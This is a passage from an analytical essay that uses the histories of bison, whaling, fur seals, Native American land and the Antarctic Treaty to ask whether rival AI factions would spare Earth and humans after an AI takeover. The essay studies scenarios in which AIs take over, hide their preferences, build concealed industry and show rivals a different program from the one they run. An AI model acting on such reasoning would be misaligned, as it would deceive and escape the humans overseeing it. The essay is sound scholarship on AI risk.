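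A few ranchers caught and bred bison, and Taylor thinks these private herds probably saved the animals from extinction. Bison survived because some people wanted to keep them and could fence them off from everyone else, but bison lost their range on the plains.

### Whales, from the largest to the smallest

Whalers took the most profitable species first. A blue whale gave about 110 barrels of oil, a fin whale around half as much, and a sei whale still less. In *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere*, Holt describes how the Antarctic fleets moved from the most profitable species to less profitable ones. By the 1980s they were hunting minke whales, a much smaller species that earlier crews had mostly ignored.

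| Antarctic season | What the fleets caught |
|---|---|
| 1930/31 | More than 40,000 whales and 3.6 million barrels of oil, over 80% of it from blue whales |
| 1937/38 | 46,000 whales but only 3.3 million barrels, because more than 40% were fin whales |
| 1961/62 to 1978/79 | 2,200 blue, 89,500 fin, and 118,300 sei and Bryde's whales in all, besides 115,600 sperm whales |
| 1985/86 | 4,969 minke whales and no other large species |

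The last row comes from *Total Catches*, which the International Whaling Commission (IWC) compiles. Governments set up the commission under a 1946 treaty to keep whaling sustainable, and its main tool in the Antarctic was a yearly catch limit of 16,000 "blue whale units". One unit equaled one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales.

Whaling companies had invented the unit in the 1930s to reduce oil production so that the price would recover. It worked tolerably well for that purpose, but it did not protect the rarest species, because a fleet could fill its quota with any mixture of whales. A gunner could use up one unit by killing one blue whale instead of two fin whales. Fin whales paid for the voyage, so ships kept killing blue whales long after they had become too scarce to be worth a voyage of their own. The stopping rule in the formula protects a remnant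 only if hunters have to make a special trip for it.

Scientists from Britain, Norway and the United States had settled on the limit of 16,000 in 1944 without knowing how many whales there were, and the Norwegian admitted that if the number was too high, "whaling will soon be a thing of the past". The commission also did not divide the total among the fleets, so each hurried to catch as much as it could before the season closed. Between 1949/50 and 1951/52 the number of catcher boats rose from 216 to 270, although the limit had not increased.

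The five countries with Antarctic fleets finally agreed on national shares in 1962. That season they caught only 11,306 of the 15,000 units allowed. In 1963 a committee of scientists that included Holt reported that fin whales could sustain a catch of about 5,000 a year, or 2,500 units. The commission chose a limit of 10,000. Many members wanted a much lower limit but voted for this one because any country could exempt itself from a decision by objecting, and they expected objections to a lower limit to bring back the old one of 15,000.

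Cheating made things worse. The Soviet Union reported killing 2,710 humpbacks in the Southern Hemisphere, but the real figure was more than 48,000, according to *Managing Leviathan* (Clapham 2016). A proposal to put international observers on the ships took 17 years to pass.

Rivalry may be only part of the explanation. The mathematician Colin Clark showed in the 1970s that even a sole owner could profit by wiping out a slow-growing stock. If whales multiply by 4 percent a year and money earns 8 percent, the owner makes more money by killing the whales and investing the proceeds. An AI whose factories doubled every year would have an even stronger reason to turn anything slower-growing into factories, unless it wanted the thing for its own sake.

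The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to set all commercial catch limits to zero from 1986. By then many of its members had given up whaling or never done any, so they lost nothing by voting for the ban. *Status of the world's baleen whales* puts Antarctic blue whales at about 1 percent of their pre-whaling numbers.

### Fleets that move on

Whalers depleted one hunting ground after another, much as they depleted one species after another. Modern whaling began in the 1860s off northern Norway, where 19 companies were operating by 1896. As the local whales ran out, the ships moved to Spitsbergen, Iceland and Shetland, and eventually to South Georgia in the South Atlantic. Clapham reports that whalers there killed more than 18,000 humpbacks by 1915 and more than 39,000 blue whales by 1936, and that both local populations collapsed. From 1925, factory ships with a ramp for hauling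 whales aboard let the fleets hunt in open ocean, far from any shore station.

*Globalization, roving bandits, and marine resources* (Berkes, Hughes and colleagues, 2006) applies the economist Mancur Olson's phrase "roving bandits" to modern fishing fleets that behave like this. UMaine's *Report Examines Threat of “Roving Bandits” to Local Fisheries* explains that these fleets have no ties to the places they fish and so no incentive to conserve them. Unlike a village, which goes hungry if it empties its own bay, a fleet can sail to the next one.

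Berkes and colleagues warn that such fleets can deplete a stock faster than regulators can respond. They add, in passages that *Marine resources and property rights* (2006) reproduces, that a small local stock may vanish before anyone notices a problem, so the rules have to exist before the resource is in danger. If industry doubled every year, AI factions that waited for clear signs of damage to Earth before negotiating might have only a few years to finish. A faction that expected to leave for other stars, where frontier selection favours those who move on quickly, would also have little stake in Earth's condition.

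### Fur seals

The fur seal hunt ended better. Fur seals feed across the North Pacific but come ashore each summer to breed on a few islands, mainly the Pribilofs, which the United States acquired with Alaska in 1867. On land, sealers could pick young males that the herd could spare. The government earned royalties on the skins. In 1872 it sent the artist and naturalist Henry Elliott to the Pribilofs to find the most profitable way to manage a sustainable harvest, according to NOAA's *North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911*.

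Anyone could hunt fur seals at sea. Crews shot both males and females and lost many of the bodies. When they killed a nursing mother, her pup starved on shore. By the 1890s the herd was shrinking fast.

The United States first acted alone when Congress banned Americans from sealing in the open North Pacific in December 1897, as the law journal article *North Pacific Sealing Convention* recounts. Canadian and Japanese crews could carry on, so the ban mainly left more seals for them. The United States, Japan and Russia had also signed a *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter* that year, but it needed Britain's agreement. Britain, which handled Canada's foreign affairs, refused.

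In 1911, all four countries agreed to ban sealing at sea and patrol for offenders. They also closed their ports to ships that took part in it, according to NOAA's *The Fur Seal Treaty of 1911*. In exchange, the United States gave Britain and Japan each 15 percent of the skins it took on the Pribilofs. The *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals* guaranteed each of them at least 1,000 skins a year and gave each a $200,000 advance, which the United States would recover from their later shares.

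Gordon's theory helps explain why 15 percent was enough. When anyone may hunt, competition uses up most of the profit, so those who stop give up little. Suppose a country's ships bring home skins worth $1 million but spend $900,000 to get them. The country gains by keeping its ships in port if it is paid more than $100,000. The United States could afford such payments because killing seals on land was cheaper and wasted fewer of them. As the herd grew, everyone's share would grow too.

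Congress then suspended commercial killing on the islands for five years. The Pribilof herd had fallen to a little over 200,000 by 1912 but grew to well over a million by the 1940s. The later *Interim Convention on Conservation of North Pacific Fur Seals* kept the ban on commercial sealing at sea.

The four governments were protecting a supply of skins, and they went on killing seals. But the treaty also exempted Indigenous people who hunted from canoes without firearms, whose catch was too small to threaten the herd. This exemption is the closest parallel in the three hunts to what people hope AIs would do for humanity.

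### How far Earth resembles a herd

The last whales were hard to hunt because they were scattered across an ocean, and for years hunters had to risk their lives to hunt the northern bison. Earth would have no such protection from AIs, because their first factories would already be on the planet.

Earth's small share of the Solar System's resources might protect it later. In the formula, w includes what hunters could earn elsewhere, and when that rises, they stop sooner and leave more behind. Antarctic whalers left the minke almost alone for more than sixty years because larger whales paid better, and turned to it when those ran out. Factions with fast-growing industry in space might likewise leave the rest of Earth alone for years or even decades, though Earth, unlike the minke, would not be safe from the start.

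AIs would probably foresee the damage better than the hunters did, but ignorance was only part of the problem. Taylor quotes a London newspaper that predicted in 1872 that the hide trade would wipe out the bison within a few years, and fisheries scientists warned in 1929 that whaling threatened the whales. The hunters kept going because anyone who stopped alone would have left the animals to somebody else, and better forecasts don't remove that incentive.

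Better measurement could still make an agreement easier to reach and enforce. Whaling countries used doubts about whale numbers to resist lower limits, and the Soviet Union hid its catches at sea for decades. Factions would find it much harder to hide what they did to Earth. But good instruments also help hunters find the last animals, so people who hoped to survive by being hard to find would have a worse chance against AIs than whales had against whalers with binoculars.

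The fur seal treaty suggests that one faction could compensate another for leaving Earth alone. Suppose two factions each own half of a finished Dyson swarm, and only one of them cares about people. That faction could give up its half of Earth's sunlight and compensate its rival for the other half. The total energy it gave up would be about as small as the amount needed to light Earth with its own lamps. During the industrial race on Earth, the caring faction might have little to offer except promises about resources that neither side had yet. The American advance of $200,000 shows one way around this problem, but it works only for a party that already has something to hand over.

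The comparison is weakest on the competitors' goals. Whalers and hide hunters wanted the animals themselves, while AIs would be more likely to want the place where people live. The bison east of the Mississippi are a closer parallel. Settlers turned the land into farms and shot bison for food, and the animals were largely gone by 1830, forty years before most of their hides were worth anything. On the Great Plains, where farms still covered less than 1 percent of the land in 1860, millions of bison were left when the hide hunters came.

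## Land left to Native Americans, and what happened when its value rose

Settlers who turned bison range into farms were usually taking land from people too. But the United States left Native Americans some land that it didn't yet want. Of the three historical contests, this one is the closest parallel to the hoped-for outcome in which AIs treat Earth as a reserve, a place that competitors leave unused by choice, by agreement or because it isn't worth taking.

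Yudkowsky uses the same history in his MIRI essay to show the limits of comparative advantage. Trading peacefully with Native Americans and leaving them their land was not guaranteed to make Europeans richer, because the land could be worth more to Europeans than its owners' labour.

### Buying land or taking it

Even so, settlers and their governments often bargained for land. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?*, a 1994 article by the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney found that treaties were frequent and battles rare until about 1830, after which war became the usual way to settle disputes. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* links the change to the standing army that the United States set up during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Until then, settlers mostly had to do their own fighting or call on a local militia, which gave them more reason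 to bargain.

The choice, as The American Conservative summarises the argument, depended on the relative costs of raiding and trading. In a simple version, land is worth V to the stronger side, which would win a war for it with probability p and spend c on the fighting. War pays only if

p × V > c

If a war would cost the stronger side c and succeed with probability p, land worth less than c/p is safe. If the land's value, V, is higher than that, the stronger side may still prefer to buy it, but will pay no more than (1 − p) × V + c. For example, if the land is worth $10 million and a war would cost $2 million and succeed nine times in ten, the stronger side will pay up to $3 million. If a better army raises its chance of winning to 99 percent and cuts the cost to $500,000, it will pay at most $600,000. Wood (1992) found this effect in American treaties, concluding in his thesis, *The elasticity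 of force*, that the government used its military strength to reduce the prices it paid for Native land.

The counts of battles and treaties can't prove that the army caused the change, since the number of settlers who wanted land was also growing. But the same logic would leave humans in a weak position after an AI takeover, because the AIs could make c very small and p almost 1. Humans' land would be safe only while the AIs had something better to do than take it, or while another faction was willing to fight them for it.

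### The Black Hills

The US Supreme Court recounted the history of the Black Hills in its 1980 opinion in *United States v. Sioux Nation*. The Sioux, a group of peoples that includes the Lakota, fought the US Army in 1866 and 1867 to keep settlers off their land. In 1904, a historian called the conflict the only war after which the United States had conceded everything its enemy demanded.

In the Fort Laramie treaty of April 1868, the government set aside about half of what is now South Dakota, including the Black Hills, for the Sioux. It promised to keep unauthorised people out and agreed that no sale of the land would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed it. The Sioux could also hunt outside the reservation for as long as there were enough bison to justify it, but hide hunters were soon killing bison by the million. A promise to leave humans alone for as long as Earth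 stayed habitable would have the same weakness, because another faction's pollution could make Earth uninhabitable and so end the promise.

Prospectors had talked about gold in the Black Hills since the 1830s. In the summer of 1874 the Army sent Lieutenant Colonel George Custer there with nearly 1,000 soldiers and teamsters, partly to check the stories. By mid-August the expedition had confirmed there was gold, and newspapers spread the news across the country.

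At first the Army tried to keep prospectors out. General Philip Sheridan ordered his troops to use force, but he also said he would support settlement if Congress ended the Sioux's treaty rights. In 1875 a government commission offered to buy the hills for $6 million or rent them for $400,000 a year. The Sioux leaders knew about the gold and refused to sell for less than $70 million. That November, Sheridan reported that President Grant had decided the Army should stop resisting the miners because he believed resistance "only increased their desire". Sheridan's officers were to carry out the order quietly and keep it confidential.

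The government then told Sioux who were hunting outside the reservation, as the treaty allowed, to return by the end of January 1876. The severe winter made that impossible, so the Army went after them. The Sioux defeated Custer at the Little Bighorn in June. When some later surrendered, the Army took their horses and weapons, which left them dependent on government food. In August Congress voted to end the food supply unless the Sioux gave up the Black Hills. Only 10 percent of the men signed the agreement, but Congress made it law in February 1877 and took more than 7 million acres.

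The treaty lasted less than nine years, and it ended only two and a half years after Custer's men confirmed the gold. The gold raised V, and c fell once the Sioux had lost their horses and guns. Each prospector who respected the treaty left the gold to others who didn't, and the government soon tired of using the Army against its own citizens. An AI faction that guarded Earth for humanity could be in the Army's position if its own allies wanted what it was guarding. It would also have to keep its promise through much faster change, since an industry that doubled every year would grow more than 400-fold in the time the treaty lasted.

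### An award the Sioux refused

The Sioux could not sue over the seizure until Congress passed a special law in 1920. They filed their claim in 1923, lost in 1942 and tried again under a later law. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million, the market value of the land in 1877, plus 5 percent annual interest, for a total of a little over $100 million. The commission of 1875 had offered about a third of the land's 1877 value.

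But the case was only about money. The Sioux did not dispute earlier rulings that Congress could break a treaty with a tribe. They argued that the Constitution required the government to pay for what it took.

The Sioux have never accepted the payment for the Black Hills, which the government holds in trust. PBS put the fund at $1.3 billion in 2011, and tribal leaders told PBS that this was a fraction of what others had taken from the hills in gold, other minerals and timber. Nobody has disclosed the true balance. Nauman reports that when CNN asked for the figure, the Oglala Sioux president, Frank Star Comes Out, called the request an underhanded way to get the tribe to accept the award and repeated that the Black Hills were not for sale.

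### Dividing what was left

In 1887 Congress passed the General Allotment Act, or Dawes Act, which divided the remaining reservations into individual plots, usually of 160, 80 or 40 acres. The government declared the rest of the land surplus and offered it for sale, according to the National Library of Medicine's *U.S. subdivides reservation land; sells off surplus*.

According to the usual figures, given in the Native Governance Center's *Allotment and Indigenous Resistance Guide* (2023), Native landholdings fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, when allotment ended. That is a loss of 90 million acres, or 65 percent. A history excerpted on Perlego gives the same starting figure but a loss of 86 million acres. On either count, the tribes lost more than three-fifths of their land in 47 years.

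According to the same history, many supporters of allotment wanted to protect Native Americans from losing more land by giving them the kind of title that white owners had. Others supported it because they expected it to speed up the loss, which it did. Allotment was also meant to encourage Native farming, but Native farming declined. According to the National Archives, plots became too small to farm effectively as several heirs inherited each one.

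Officials also decided how much land was surplus, and the Native Governance Center reports that they often chose the most productive parts. AIs could do something similar with sunlight without breaking a promise to provide what people need. If they measured that need by the 800 gigawatts that human bodies burn, more than 99.999 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth would be surplus.

### How much land the tribes lost

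*Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest estimate of the losses. The researchers compiled 616,157 records from treaties, maps of land cessions, legal claims and tribes' own archives. They compared the earliest documented lands of each tribe in the contiguous United States with the land that federal or state governments recognise as tribal today.

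They found a loss of 98.9 percent, but that figure counts an area once for every tribe with a documented presence there. On average, nearly eight tribes had links to each area, though not always at the same time. If each area is counted only once, tribal land shrank from 7.0 million square kilometres to 0.43 million, a loss of 93.9 percent. About 42 percent of the tribes have no recognised land at all. The others have an average of 2.6 percent of their former area, and half of them have 0.4 percent or less.

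The 138 million acres that tribes still held in 1887 were about 8 percent of the larger area. Allotment took most of this small remainder, which earlier treaties and laws had left them.

Farrell and colleagues also compared the quality of the land:

| Measure | Tribal land today, compared with historical land |
|---|---|
| Days above 100 °F (38 °C) | Nearly 2 more a year |
| Rain and snow | 23% less |
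| Drought | Less severe on average, but worse for 36% of tribes |
| Wildfire hazard | No clear difference on average, but higher for 48% of tribes |
| Oil and gas basins | 19% less likely to lie beneath it |
| Terrain | 21% lower and 29% less rugged |

The oil and gas result fits the idea that the stronger side leaves the less valuable land, but the study's measure of mineral value covers only oil and gas, so it excludes the gold of the Black Hills. Officials also couldn't have known where most of the oil was. They moved many tribes to what is now Oklahoma, which turned out to have a great deal of it. When Oklahoma is included, the study finds no clear difference in the share of tribal land with producing wells.

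The terrain result seems to imply that the land Native Americans hold today is better for farming than their former territories. But the comparison uses the whole of those territories, including mountains, so it can't show which parts of a reservation settlers bought.

Farrell and colleagues mapped past territories by county because many tribes moved with the seasons and had no fixed borders. They counted a whole county as a tribe's land even if the tribe used only a corner of it, which would exaggerate the loss, while gaps in the records would hide some of the loss. Their figure for tribal land today, about 105 million acres, also includes census areas in Oklahoma where many other people own land. That is more than twice what tribes held in 1934, so the study probably understates how much ownership tribes lost.

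Farrell and colleagues point out that the extra heat on tribal land is harder to bear because people with fixed boundaries can't move somewhere cooler. Nobody in the nineteenth century chose that land with global warming in mind. Humans confined to Earth would also be unable to move if a Dyson swarm altered the climate.

### Whether Earth could become more valuable

Low value did protect some land. More than half of the tribes in the study still have a recognised land base, and tribal nations still deal with Washington as governments. But land that seems worthless can become valuable more than once. Miners came to the Black Hills for gold, and companies later came for uranium. One of them won federal approval in June after more than a decade of local opposition, according to *EnCore OK'd to build South Dakota's first uranium mine tapping underground brine* (McBride, 2026). Elsewhere, companies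 have staked claims for more than 100 lithium projects, and *How the Rush to Mine the Metal of the Future* (Hansel, Samon Ros and Myskow, 2026) counts tribes among the most affected. Interest can also fade, and active mining claims in the Black Hills fell by 20 percent in less than a year, to 9,973, according to *Mapping Claims Update* (2026) by the Black Hills Clean Water Alliance, which campaigns against the mines.

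New technology could similarly raise Earth's value to AIs, though any examples are speculative. Better cooling would let them mine deep rock that would otherwise take thousands of years to extract. A way to turn any matter completely into energy would let them get as much energy from Earth's mass as the Sun emits in about 45 million years.

Most inventions that made Earth more valuable to an AI would make other planets more valuable too. Miners wanted the Black Hills because gold is scarce, but matter in general is plentiful, and Jupiter has far more of it than Earth and no inhabitants. An AI would have a special reason to take Earth only if it needed something that was hard to find elsewhere. Ores might be an example, because water and a moving crust have concentrated some metals here in ways that may be rare on planets without them. Living things are unique to Earth as far as anyone knows,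 but an AI that wanted the information in them could copy it and leave them where they were.

The Black Hills became more important to the United States over time, whereas Earth would become less important to the AIs as they built in space. The danger might return much later, once the easier material ran out, just as whalers turned to minke whales after depleting the larger species.

A reserve would also have to last a very long time. If each century brought a 1 percent chance of a discovery that made Earth worth taking, the reserve would have a 37 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years and almost no chance of lasting 100,000. The risk might fall as the AIs ran out of things to discover. When they made a promise, they would also know far more about Earth than American officials knew about the Black Hills in 1868, so they would be less likely to regret it.

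### Law, opinion and shared humanity

Native Americans could appeal to laws that the stronger side had made for itself. Those laws helped only slowly and in part, and Congress also used laws to take the Black Hills and divide the reservations. AIs might have no equivalent of the constitutional rule that let the Sioux win compensation, or might not extend it to humans.

Newspaper reports of gold created public demand to open the Black Hills, and well-meaning reformers supported allotment. Later generations of Americans came to see the seizure of the Black Hills as wrong, and in 1975 a federal court wrote that "a more ripe and rank case of dishonorable dealings" would probably never be found in history. Judges could reach that view partly because they saw the Sioux as people like themselves. AIs might not see humans that way, although those trained on human writing might retain some of the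 same ideas about fairness.

Shared humanity did more to keep Native Americans alive than to protect their land. The government spent at least $43 million on food for the Sioux over about 75 years, more than twice what the Black Hills were worth in 1877. But the rations were often poor and never enough, and Congress had used the threat of hunger to get the Black Hills. An AI with a faint concern for people might likewise feed them and still take Earth.

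Law and public pressure can still protect particular places. In February 2026 the US Forest Service allowed a company to drill for graphite at 18 sites near Pe' Sla, a sacred place in the Black Hills. The sites were inside a two-mile buffer zone that the agency and several tribes had agreed on in 2016, according to Schafer. Nine Sioux tribes and three nonprofit groups sued. A federal judge stopped the drilling because the plaintiffs were likely to win, KOTA Radio reports, and the company withdrew. The tribes needed a court that would rule against its own government and an agency that would obey the court. Humans would have neither unless the AI factions had built similar institutions to settle their own disputes and let humans use them.

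## Antarctica, and whether AIs could agree to reserve Earth

The United States broke its promise to the Sioux in less than nine years. But rival governments have kept the promise they made to one another in 1991 not to mine Antarctica, where nobody lived. If AI factions could make and keep a similar promise about Earth, none of them would fall behind the others by leaving it alone. But it is also very hard to make money in Antarctica, so the agreement may be only part of the reason no one has mined it.

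### How rivals froze their claims

Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. The Argentine, Chilean and British claims overlap, and in the late 1940s rivalry around the Antarctic Peninsula seemed to be heading for open conflict, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Scientists and politicians fall into step*. Some governments also feared that the United States and the Soviet Union would bring the Cold War to the continent. A joint research effort in 1957 and 1958 showed that these countries could work together there, and they were among the twelve that then signed *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959).

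The Antarctic Treaty bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions in Antarctica. It leaves existing territorial claims unresolved: countries keep their claims but don't have to recognise anyone else's, and no country may make a new one. Nothing a country does there while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, which removes much of the reason to race to build bases.

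Each country with a vote may also send observers to any part of Antarctica at any time. *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 60 inspections between 1961 and early 2024. In 2020 American inspectors visited South Korean, Italian and Chinese stations after giving about 36 hours' notice, and found no violations.

The treaty did not cover mining. In 1988, after years of talks, governments adopted a convention that would have allowed it under controls. In May 1989 the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, refused to sign, and France sided with Australia that August. Campaigners had been working for this, and *World Park Antarctica*, by the environmental coalition ASOC, describes a petition that gained 1.5 million signatures in less than a year. The convention could not take effect without Australia and France, so governments abandoned it.

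They replaced it with the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991), which makes the continent a "natural reserve, devoted to peace and science" and bans all mineral activity except research. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* (2016) explains that 2048 is the first year a country can demand a review conference, though many people think the ban ends then. Even after a review, all 26 countries that had a vote in 1991 would have to ratify any change to the ban, and the change would have to include binding rules on mining.

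Any country may leave the Protocol on two years' notice if a review conference adopts a change that hasn't come into force three years later. So no country could leave this way before 2053, or without a majority first voting for the change.

### How much the ice did

Governments had little reason to break the mining ban. In 1989 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported in *Potential Mineral Resources in Antarctica* that nobody knew of a deposit there worth mining. Ice covers about 98 percent of the land. A ton of ore would have had to contain $200 to $400 worth of metal to cover the cost of extracting it. Gold ore that valuable would have been about ten times as rich as the deposits companies were then developing in the western United States. Oil prices would have had to at least double for drilling to be profitable. Nearly all the promising minerals were also plentiful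 in places easier to reach.

Mining Antarctica still looks unprofitable. CSIS's *The Structural Barriers to Resource Extraction in Antarctica* cites a geologist's estimate that Antarctic oil would need a price above $200 a barrel, while the record is about $150. William Muntean, who wrote the paper, calls the legal and political obstacles insignificant compared with the natural ones. Nobody mined Antarctica commercially in the three decades before the ban, which supports his view, although from 1977 governments had asked their citizens to hold off while they negotiated.

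The treaty probably did more to keep the peace than to prevent mines, since cold and distance had not kept rival governments from setting up bases in the 1940s. It also makes mining less attractive. Muntean points out that a company in Antarctica could not stop a competitor from working the same deposit, and would have to let foreign inspectors see its operations.

The sea around Antarctica is a better test of the system, because people already make money there from krill, small shrimp-like animals that whales and penguins eat. A commission of 26 countries and the European Union manages the fishery and decides by consensus. In 2009 it promised a network of protected areas. It has created only two, and in October 2026 it failed for the tenth year in a row to agree on more, or on new rules for krill (Heath, 2026, *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*). The krill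 season also ended early again (Sandle, 2026, *Antarctic krill fishery closes early again*). *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute* (Heilprin, 2026) describes growing pressure to expand the catch. Many of these governments agreed to give up Antarctic mining, which they didn't want to do anyway, but they have been unable to agree on protecting krill, which some of them want to catch.

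Requiring consensus has helped protect Antarctica, but it has also blocked further protection. In 1989 Australia and France could stop the mining convention by refusing to join it, and now a few refusals are enough to block protected areas at sea. Suppose AI factions could also change their rules only by consensus. If they started with a ban on building on Earth, a single faction that cared about people could keep the ban in place. But if Earth was open to everyone at the start, one indifferent faction could stop the others from making it a reserve.

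The mining ban may also get harder to keep. In 2020 a Russian firm announced it had found more than 500 billion barrels of potential oil and gas in the Southern Ocean, and the chairman of the US Senate's foreign relations committee raised this at a hearing in February 2026. According to The Week's *Valuable minerals under Antarctica’s melting ice could mean a drilling-ban reversal*, researchers expect melting to make Antarctic minerals more worth mining over the coming centuries.

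### What a shared reserve would do for two factions

Suppose two equally strong AI factions are about to expand into space. If only one keeps using Earth, it gets a 2 percent lead, and they later divide everything within reach in proportion to their size. If both leave Earth alone, a billionth of the total goes unused, the upper limit Greenblatt suggested in his notes for Redwood Research.

| | B leaves Earth alone | B uses Earth |
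|---|---|---|
| **A leaves Earth alone** | Each gets 50%, minus half a billionth of the total | A gets 49.5%, B gets 50.5% |
| **A uses Earth** | A gets 50.5%, B gets 49.5% | Each gets 50% |

The two factions remain equally matched whether both use Earth or both leave it alone. By agreeing to a reserve, each gives up only half a billionth of the total. A faction that held back while its rival didn't would lose half a percent, ten million times as much, and Earth would be ruined anyway.

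If neither faction cares about Earth, though, neither has a reason to agree to spare it. Each does very slightly better when both use the planet than when both spare it, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement would let each faction spare Earth without giving the other an advantage, but neither would have a reason to want one. In Antarctica, that reason came partly from the public, through campaigns and elected governments.

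Now suppose both factions value an intact Earth at a millionth of everything within reach. Both would much prefer the reserve to a free-for-all. But each would gain half a percent by secretly breaking the agreement, so they would need a way to enforce it.

If only A cares about Earth, it has to compensate B for half a billionth of the total, much as the United States paid Britain and Japan to stop hunting fur seals at sea. Including its own loss, A gives up about a billionth, so the deal is worthwhile if A values Earth at even slightly more than that. But B could hold out for more. If A valued Earth at a millionth, B might demand nearly all of that, about 2,000 times what B would give up. A would therefore have good reason to hide how much it cared.

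So one faction's faint concern could be enough to save Earth, whether it came from training or from hope of a reward, provided the factions could make a deal and rely on it.

### Cheating and latecomers

Suppose a faction gains g by cheating if nobody notices, and loses L if its rival catches it, which happens with probability q. The threat of punishment deters cheating when

q × L > (1 − q) × g

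If B would gain half a percent of everything by cheating (g) and lose 5 percent if caught (L), A needs only about a 9 percent chance of catching B to deter it. Ending the agreement would not impose that loss. If B doesn't care about Earth and A responds to cheating by using Earth too, B goes back to 50 percent of everything and has lost almost nothing. A would have to threaten something B values, such as its solar collectors.

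Factories, mines and waste heat on Earth would be easy to see from orbit. Secret industry elsewhere would be harder to find, and a faction could build it up until the faction was strong enough to ignore the agreement. Suppose a hidden site starts with a thousandth of a rival's industry. If it doubles every month while the rival's industry doubles every year, it will catch up in about eleven months.

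Antarctic inspections would be far too slow for an agreement between AIs to reserve Earth. Countries have carried out about one a year on average, and the Americans inspected the Chinese station three years after construction began. In three years, an industry that doubled annually would grow eightfold. Countries are also supposed to report their plans in advance, but according to CSIS, by the 2023 treaty meeting only 10 of the 29 voting countries had filed an annual report in each of the past ten years. The treaty meetings have been secretive, though *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* (Walters, 2026) reports that the minutes of the 2026 meeting in Hiroshima came out in less than a month.

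Newcomers are another difficulty, though the Antarctic system has absorbed them fairly well. It began with twelve countries, and 58 attended the Hiroshima meeting. Any member that does substantial research in Antarctica can earn a vote. China got its vote in 1985 and had five stations by 2024. But the treaty can't bind a country that doesn't join, and the Protocol only requires its members to draw such a country's attention to what that country is doing.

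A new AI faction might appear if an existing one split or if people built another AI. If it grew no faster than the established factions, they could let it grow without risking their lead, but it could still ruin Earth while it was small. To prevent that, the established factions would have to keep it off the planet. This would take few of their resources once they were much larger, but they would need to care enough to do it.

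### Why AIs might bargain better than governments

AIs might be able to come close to reading one another's minds, which governments can't do. Two programs that can read each other's code could play a prisoner's dilemma once, with each written to cooperate if the other's code is identical to its own and to defect otherwise. Both would then cooperate. Neither side would gain by switching to a treacherous program, because the other program would detect the change and defect.

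This would be much harder for real factions. Today's AI models consist of billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably read a model's intentions from them. A superintelligence might learn how, but a faction could still show its rival one program and run another, so the rival would have to inspect the computers as well as the code.

The factions could also build a joint successor, a new AI that pursued both sets of aims, and hand their machines over to it. Neither would then have to trust the other's promises, though each would have to check the successor's design and make sure the other had not held back any machines. A successor that gave equal weight to both factions' aims would spare Earth on the same condition as before, that A valued the planet at more than about a billionth of everything.

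War would waste resources that the factions could otherwise divide, and the factions might be better than governments at predicting who would win. That would give them a strong reason to make some kind of deal. The deal need not include a reserve, because factions that were indifferent to humanity and bargained perfectly would agree to use Earth.

### Why they might bargain worse

Fast growth could make an agreement obsolete before it took effect. The Antarctic Treaty's environmental protocol came into force more than six years after governments adopted it. An industry that doubled every year would grow about 80-fold in that time. It would also quadruple during the two years' notice required to leave the protocol.

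AIs could negotiate far faster than diplomats, perhaps in seconds, but they would still have to send inspectors and build sensors. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, argues that faster technological progress doesn't speed up everything else equally, so human decisions can fall behind. For AI factions, the problem would be that physical checks fell behind the factories they were meant to cover.

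The balance of power could also shift. Two equal factions might sign an agreement, but if a breakthrough then doubled one faction's growth rate, it might no longer need the agreement a year later. If both saw this coming, the one that expected to fall behind might prefer to fight at once. The joint successor would avoid this problem, but only if the factions could build it before either pulled ahead.

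The AIs' threats might also be unequal, since a reckless rival could threaten Earth to extract concessions from a faction that cared about it. The Antarctic countries had less to fear from this kind of blackmail, because none of them had a population on the continent to protect.

I expect superintelligences would be better than governments at finding deals, but I am much less sure they could enforce those deals during the first few years of an industrial race, when Earth would be in the most danger.

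### Humans outside the agreement

Penguins and seals benefit from the Antarctic agreements, though they had no part in making them. Humans could benefit from a reserve on Earth in the same way. The AI factions would not have to treat humans as equals or consult them, either when creating the reserve or when later changing its terms.

Humans would have little power to enforce the reserve, since a faction could remove them more easily as its industry grew. People could try to bargain earlier, while they could still do serious damage. But they would then be asking the AIs to give up resources when those resources mattered most to the AIs' growth, and the AIs could break the promise more easily each time their industry doubled.

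No outside authority enforces the Antarctic Treaty either. NTI's *Antarctic Treaty* notes that the treaty has a technical secretariat but no body to oversee how countries carry it out. *Failing to learn from inspections* (2015), an editorial in *Antarctic Science*, calls the continent "self-policing", since each country applies its own laws to its own people there. This works because the members watch one another and mostly want the system to last. Campaigners had no vote under the treaty, but they could influence governments that did. People under AI rule could have similar influence only if some AI faction cared what they thought.

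### Leaving seven eighths of the Solar System alone

An astrophysicist and a philosopher have proposed a much larger reserve. *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (Elvis and Milligan, 2019) argues that humanity should use no more than an eighth of the Solar System's exploitable material while its economy is still growing exponentially. The exploitable material excludes the Sun, and perhaps Jupiter if its gravity makes it too hard to mine.

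Elvis and Milligan chose an eighth as the limit because an economy that has used that much is only three doublings from using everything. They estimate that a space economy growing at 3.5 percent a year, roughly the long-run rate for iron, would reach the limit in about 400 years. It would then have only 60 years to stop growing before it ran out.

An eighth of the asteroid belt alone contains more than a million times as much iron as all known reserves on Earth. But a million is only about 20 doublings, and adding the icy bodies beyond Neptune, with perhaps ten times the belt's material, would allow little more than 60 extra years of growth. Elvis and Milligan want to set the limit now because it will be easier to agree on before anyone has a business that depends on breaking it.

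For AI factions, an eighth might be much too late. If slowing down takes S years and industry doubles every T years, the factions must start when they have used a fraction

2^(−S/T)

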